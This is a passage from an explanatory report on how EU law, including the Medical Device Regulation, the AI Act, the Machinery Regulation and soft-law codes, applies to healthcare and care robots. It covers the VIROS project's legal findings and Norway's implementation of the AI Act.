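In early 2021, the VIROS team wanted this law revised because it did not adequately protect people against threats to mental health from healthcare robots. The project's entry in Cristin lists no publication behind the finding, and the University of Oslo's list of project publications from 2022 to 2024 contains none on the subject. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023), a related article by a project member, examined how the Medical Device Regulation and the proposed AI Act would fit together for medical AI, but it appeared two years after the finding. Without the team's reasoning, it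 is hard to tell which threats they meant or how they wanted to change the text.

Outside the project, Ebers (2024) argues more fully for a similar conclusion in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*: current requirements mainly concern physical safety, and there are no established standards for the dangers to mental health when robots interact with patients. The article appeared in the same special issue as Mahler's, most of which came from a Lisbon conference that the NRCCL helped to organise (Raposo and Bygrave, 2024, *Introduction*). Ebers's work belonged to a robotics project in Munich, however, so it is independent support for the VIROS finding rather than the missing publication.

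Ebers traces the gap to the split between EU law, which regulates the device, and national law and professional ethics, which regulate the doctor or nurse and protect the patient's dignity, autonomy and trust. This split works for a scalpel because a surgeon controls it. A robot that talks to a depressed patient with no professional present does part of the professional's job, but the rules for professionals can't ensure that its software works well.

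Arguably, the Regulation already covers risks to mental health, because it requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. A technical standard for testing how patients react to a robot could then solve the problem without changing the Regulation. This argument is plausible, but it only helps with robots that fall under the Regulation.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation often doesn't cover care robots, because the manufacturer's stated purpose largely decides whether a product is a medical device. Ebers reports that more and more manufacturers label their products as lifestyle or care products to avoid the Regulation. Germany's Federal Supreme Court has held that manufacturers may not arbitrarily exclude a medical purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has so far emphasised the manufacturer's intention, but it has not yet had to decide a case of likely evasion. A robot sold to keep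 older people company may therefore fall outside the medical rules, even if a lonely person becomes as attached to it as a patient would to a therapy robot. Ebers wants basic rules and an outside audit for all robots and AI systems in health care.

In practice, the Medical Device Regulation is also stricter about learning. Notified bodies don't certify devices that keep learning after sale. They require the manufacturer to freeze the software, and a later change that significantly affects safety or performance needs a new assessment. The same robot might therefore be allowed to keep learning as a delivery machine but not as a medical device. Ebers thinks this is appropriate given the possible harm. One proposal would let manufacturers make certain changes without a new assessment. Because small permitted changes can add up, Ebers would combine it with regular audits.

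The AI Act fills few of these gaps. It treats a medical device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, which in practice means class IIa or higher on the Medical Device Regulation's four-step scale. The Act gives patients the right to complain to an authority and to have some decisions explained, but Ebers points out that it places no duties on manufacturers towards patients.

Ebers also suggested considering a sectoral approach for medicine, in which medical rules would replace the AI Act's. The European Union chose that approach for machinery in 2026 but left medical devices in Section A. The Commission had proposed moving them too in December 2025, in a separate revision of the Medical Device Regulation. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be set aside where a product law such as the Medical Device Regulation protects people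 at least as well. This could remove some contradictions between the two laws. It won't address the threats to mental health that VIROS reported, because the Omnibus didn't amend the Medical Device Regulation.

### When a hacker can move the robot

An intruder who takes control of a robot can defeat most of the safeguards described so far. In 2021 Mahler and Fosch-Villaronga, the Leiden specialist who had advised VIROS, argued that EU law addressed this danger through separate rules for the physical safety of products and for cybersecurity. The EU had created a framework for certifying cybersecurity but did not require certification for robots. A care robot could therefore pass its safety assessment even if an intruder could easily steer it into a patient. They concluded that lawmakers should treat cybersecurity as an inseparable part of safety.

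Two later laws have closed much of this gap. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard, so an assessment of the medicine robot's safety now has to consider hacking too. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets mandatory cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which would include the robot. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of the Act's duties start in December 2027. That text also excludes products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation, so the security requirements in the medical rules would apply instead to the version of the robot that treats depression.

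The laws are still separate and only partly linked. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. But this rule is in a part of the AI Act that no longer applies directly to machinery, so the maker of the medicine robot can't use it for the emergency stop unless the Commission writes something similar into the Machinery Regulation by 2028.

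## Does Europe need a law for robots, and how much can soft law do?

The manufacturer of the medicine robot has to follow several EU laws, but none is specifically about robots. In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules on robotics, which called on the European Commission to propose legislation on the legal questions that robots and AI would raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The EU passed separate laws instead, and the VIROS lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough.

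### What the Parliament wanted

Mahler lists the resolution's topics, which include ethics, data, liability, care robots, self-driving vehicles and the technical enhancement of the human body. The Parliament also wanted an EU agency for robotics and AI. The Parliament cited the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. It applied these laws to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be turned into machine code.

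Liability was one of the harder topics. The Parliament thought that a robot with enough autonomy might be more than a tool, which would raise the question of who is responsible for any damage it causes.

The Commission set up expert groups on ethics and liability, then dealt with the topics piecemeal, mainly through the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In 2022 it proposed a directive on liability for AI, which the EU later abandoned. The EU did revise its general rules on defective products in 2024. It has no robotics agency. The nearest equivalent is the AI Office, which the Commission set up in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act.

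### Mahler's case for going step by step

Some lawyers still want a single law. Vecellio Segate and Daly proposed one in 2023 for smart robots that work alongside people. In his 2024 article, Mahler calls the idea tempting but declines to support it for now.

Mahler's argument relies on the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Nobody can predict a technology's effects well until many people use it, but by then it is hard to control. He concludes that the EU should legislate gradually. It had just adopted two large laws, and he wants to see how they work before adding another. He also thinks that many questions about the use of robots depend too much on the setting for a general law to answer. A rule on how many robots one nurse may supervise is useful in a hospital but not in a shopping centre, so national or sectoral rules could settle these questions later.

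The dilemma supports only part of this. Its first half is a reason to wait, but its second half is a reason to act before hospitals have bought hundreds of robots and reorganised their work around them. Waiting is safe only if the EU can notice problems early and change the law quickly. The evidence that it can change the law quickly is mixed. The EU amended the AI Act two years after adopting it, but one of the main effects for robots was to postpone duties. The slow spread of robots supports Mahler's case, since delay does little harm while few patients encounter them.

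The trial period he wanted had barely begun by late 2026. Most of the Machinery Regulation did not yet apply, so nobody could judge how well the two laws work together.

Mahler also relies on the AI Act to protect fundamental rights, which the Machinery Regulation doesn't explicitly do. If robots turn out to threaten those rights in new ways, the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act, but only within areas the Act already lists, such as employment, policing and access to essential services. Care at home isn't on the list, though a lawyer might argue that a municipality's care robot belongs under public services.

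### Lintvedt's case for a broader framework

Whereas Mahler starts from what the existing laws cover, Lintvedt (2024), in *Under the Robot's Gaze*, starts from what it is like to have a robot in the room. She draws on gaze theory, which studies the power involved in looking at someone, and on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell without being seen. Michel Foucault later argued that prisoners who might be watched at any moment would start to control their own behaviour.

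Lintvedt applies this to social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Their "gaze" extends beyond the visual because they have many kinds of sensors, and it also has a psychological side. She argues that their constant capacity for surveillance gives them disciplinary power over people. In her view, EU rules focus too narrowly on particular functions and miss the wider effects of a robot's presence. She therefore wants a broader framework that addresses this imbalance of power.

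The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition illustrate her point about functions. The Act bans software that reads nurses' emotions at work but allows it for patients, classing it as high-risk. Neither rule applies to a robot that only follows the nurse and the patient around the ward, however much it bothers them.

The GDPR is a harder case for Lintvedt, because it applies whenever a robot processes personal data, whatever the robot is for. But she has found a real gap in it. A robot standing in a patient's bedroom with all its sensors off collects no data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. If the patient can't tell that the sensors are off, she may still behave as though they were on.

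Her argument is weaker on who holds the power. Unlike a prison guard, a care robot usually can't punish people. Any power seems to belong to the municipality, the manufacturer or the relative who receives the data, and the law already places duties on some of them. The disciplinary effect is also an empirical claim. The older people in the MECS project didn't want robots that would watch them, which fits the theory, but they were judging an idea, and someone who lives with a robot might stop noticing it after a month.

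Even if the theory is right, Europe may not need a comprehensive law. A short rule requiring every robot in a home to show clearly whether its sensors are on would deal with the bedroom case. The argument for a broad framework is stronger if a robot's presence affects people in so many ways that lawmakers would need dozens of such rules.

Lintvedt and Sandvik give this some support in *Robots*, a 2025 handbook chapter. They describe the rules on robots as fragmented and find no specific law on human-robot interaction. One of their examples is Spot, a four-legged robot made for industrial inspection. The manufacturer also markets it to police, and some American police forces have used it in house searches. Lintvedt and Sandvik suspect that it is used there to intimidate people, since it can do little else. Rules for inspection machines would not address intimidation, but a law on police conduct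 could, and this is the kind of sectoral solution that Mahler prefers.

The chapter also shows that countries can reach a similar result with or without a new law. Norway and the United Kingdom treat childlike sex dolls as illegal under existing criminal law, while Denmark, Germany and Australia passed new laws against them.

In practice, Mahler and Lintvedt hold fairly similar positions. Mahler accepts that robots will need new forms of regulation in the medium to long term. Lintvedt calls for a comprehensive framework, which could consist of several laws. They differ mainly on timing and on whether a robot's presence is a suitable subject for general rules.

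### The trouble with "high-risk"

Mahler wants to give the AI Act a chance, but he criticises how the EU describes it. Policymakers often present the Act as a pyramid with four levels. AI with unacceptable risk is illegal, high-risk AI has to meet strict requirements, limited-risk AI has some transparency duties, and minimal-risk AI has almost none. Mahler analysed this approach in a 2022 article on the draft Act and returned to it in "Risk Narrative", his chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025). Both are VIROS outputs.

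He finds that most of the pyramid is missing from the law, because "unacceptable", "limited" and "minimal" risk are not legal categories. The word "risk" appears 776 times in the Act and its annexes, but the Act makes only two distinctions based on the level of risk. It separates high-risk AI systems from other AI systems, and general-purpose models that present "systemic risk" from those that don't.

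The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. This works for a surgical robot, because an engineer can look up how often such machines injure patients and how badly. But the Act also uses "risk" for threats to fundamental rights, where lawyers usually weigh arguments instead of estimating probabilities. The Commission gave no figures that would let outsiders check why one use is high-risk and another isn't. Mahler concludes that the classification resulted more from political negotiation than from calculation. He considers this legitimate, but not what a reader would expect from "a clearly defined risk-based approach".

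He also distinguishes risk regulation, which tries to reduce risk, from risk-based regulation, which adjusts the burden of the rules to the expected danger. The high-risk category belongs to the second kind. Putting a robot's software in that category makes people safer only once the manufacturer carries out the duties that come with it.

"Risk" can also mean different things for the same product. Software that reads a patient's emotions may be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act. Once the manufacturer has dealt with the main dangers, the remaining risk may be acceptable under Article 9, so the software can go on sale. An authority may later decide that it "presents a risk" under Article 79. Mahler calls the result a "risk-regulatory cacophony".

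Some of this is unavoidable. Manufacturers need to know their duties before they build a product, so lawmakers have to use broad categories, just as they set a speed limit without testing each driver. Mahler would have preferred a neutral label, such as "Category A systems", and notes that the Machinery Regulation lists machines that need stricter checks without calling them high-risk. A new label wouldn't change anyone's duties, but it might stop a hospital from assuming that a robot outside the high-risk category is harmless.

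### Codes that nobody has to sign

Most AI is outside that category. Irina Orssich, a Commission official who worked on the Act, writes in the volume by Raue and colleagues that the vast majority of AI systems face no additional obligations under it. Their makers and users may follow voluntary codes of conduct instead. *Balancing public interest, fundamental rights, and innovation* (Gille, Tropmann-Frick and Schomacker, 2024) describes these systems as everyday applications with a limited ability to do harm. That description fits a spam filter, but it is more doubtful for a companion robot, which might be in the same group if it doesn't read emotions and no AI component is responsible for its safety.

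Article 95 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct, which companies or their associations can write. A code can apply some or all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to other AI systems. It can also pursue further aims, including preventing harm to vulnerable people. A code for care robots could, for instance, commit manufacturers to testing how frail patients react to a machine, which the Machinery Regulation may not require.

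Bygrave discussed these codes in a March 2024 talk subtitled "a case of no sticks, no carrots?" (University of Oslo, *Regulation of "low-risk" AI systems under the forthcoming AI Act*, 2024). He and Rebecca Schmidt also wrote a paper on soft law for AI that isn't high-risk.

The incentives do look weak. A company breaks no law by ignoring the codes and gains no legal advantage by following them. Signing may even create a legal risk, because EU consumer law can treat a company as misleading its customers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm commitment in it. A company might still sign to improve its reputation, or to prepare for its product becoming high-risk. The best incentive would probably come from buyers. If Norwegian municipalities bought care robots only from makers that followed a certain code, companies would have to follow it to sell to them, even though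 the code would still be legally voluntary.

It is unclear whether anyone had completed an Article 95 code by late 2026. A company can write its own code, and the Act doesn't require the company to register it, so a code could exist without attracting much notice. Under the 2024 text, the Commission has until August 2028 to evaluate how well the codes work.

Other forms of soft law, such as harmonised standards, have more force. According to Mahler, there were 1,315 harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive in February 2024. Manufacturers have a good reason to follow them, because products that meet the standards are presumed to comply with the directive. The EU's Court of Justice held in March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so they are only partly "soft" law.

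The EU can also threaten to legislate. The AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and the Commission encourages codes of practice on how to apply them. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission may impose common rules if it finds such a code inadequate. This gives companies a reason to write a good code, but no comparable threat backs Article 95.

The standards support the team's hypothesis that soft law suits smart robotics, because they give engineers the detail that a statute lacks. The Article 95 codes suggest that soft law may work poorly unless legislation also provides incentives.

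### Norway's room for manoeuvre

Norway needs its own law to put the AI Act into effect. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set out a plan for that law to apply from late summer 2026. Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, reported that it wasn't in place when the EU's next set of AI rules took effect that August. *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), an opinion piece in Digi.no by an executive at an AI governance company, gave 2027 as the year of adoption. On 9 October, Funderud (2026), in *Nye KI-regler*, still described the ban on reading employees' emotions as coming "soon".

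The delay matters more for a Norwegian hospital than for manufacturers, who have to meet the EU's rules anyway to sell their robots in the EU. The hospital won't have the AI Act's duties for users until the Norwegian law applies, although the GDPR already covers its use of patients' and employees' data.

The VIROS lawyers regularly discussed how far Norway can depart from the EU's version. The University of Oslo's list of project publications includes three talks with *Norges handlingsrom* ("Norway's room for manoeuvre") in the title. Bygrave, Mahler and Lintvedt gave one together in 2022, and Lintvedt and Bygrave each gave one in 2023. The list also credits Lintvedt with a contribution to a 2023 news article on the subject. That year, Live Sunniva Hjort and Mahler corrected five misunderstandings about the AI Act in the newspaper *Aftenposten*.

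Norway can choose whether to adopt the parts of the AI Act that fall outside the European Economic Area agreement, through which EU rules reach the country. Norway's data protection authority recommended adopting the whole Act, according to MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition*.

The project's contact with government is harder to trace. The University of Oslo's *VIROS project discussed in meeting with Minister of Digitalisation* (2019) is a brief notice that someone mentioned the project at such a meeting. The notice is dated 25 September 2019, six days before VIROS officially began, so the minister can't have heard any findings. The publication list contains no response to an official consultation, but researchers often leave these out, and the government only sent out its draft AI law for consultation in 2025, after the project had ended.

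Mahler has had more direct contact with rule-making. According to his biography on the blog where he summarised his work on machinery, he advised the Commission while it prepared the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and he helps develop AI standards. The biography doesn't connect either role with VIROS.

This is good evidence that the team took part in the debate, but it doesn't show that the project changed a legal text. The 2022 article and talk came early enough to affect the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, but no public record links them to a change in the draft. Most of the project's detailed legal work came too late to change the drafts. Mahler's article on the Machinery Regulation appeared more than a year after the EU adopted it, and his proposal for a neutral label came after the AI Act became law. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it kept the term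 "high-risk".
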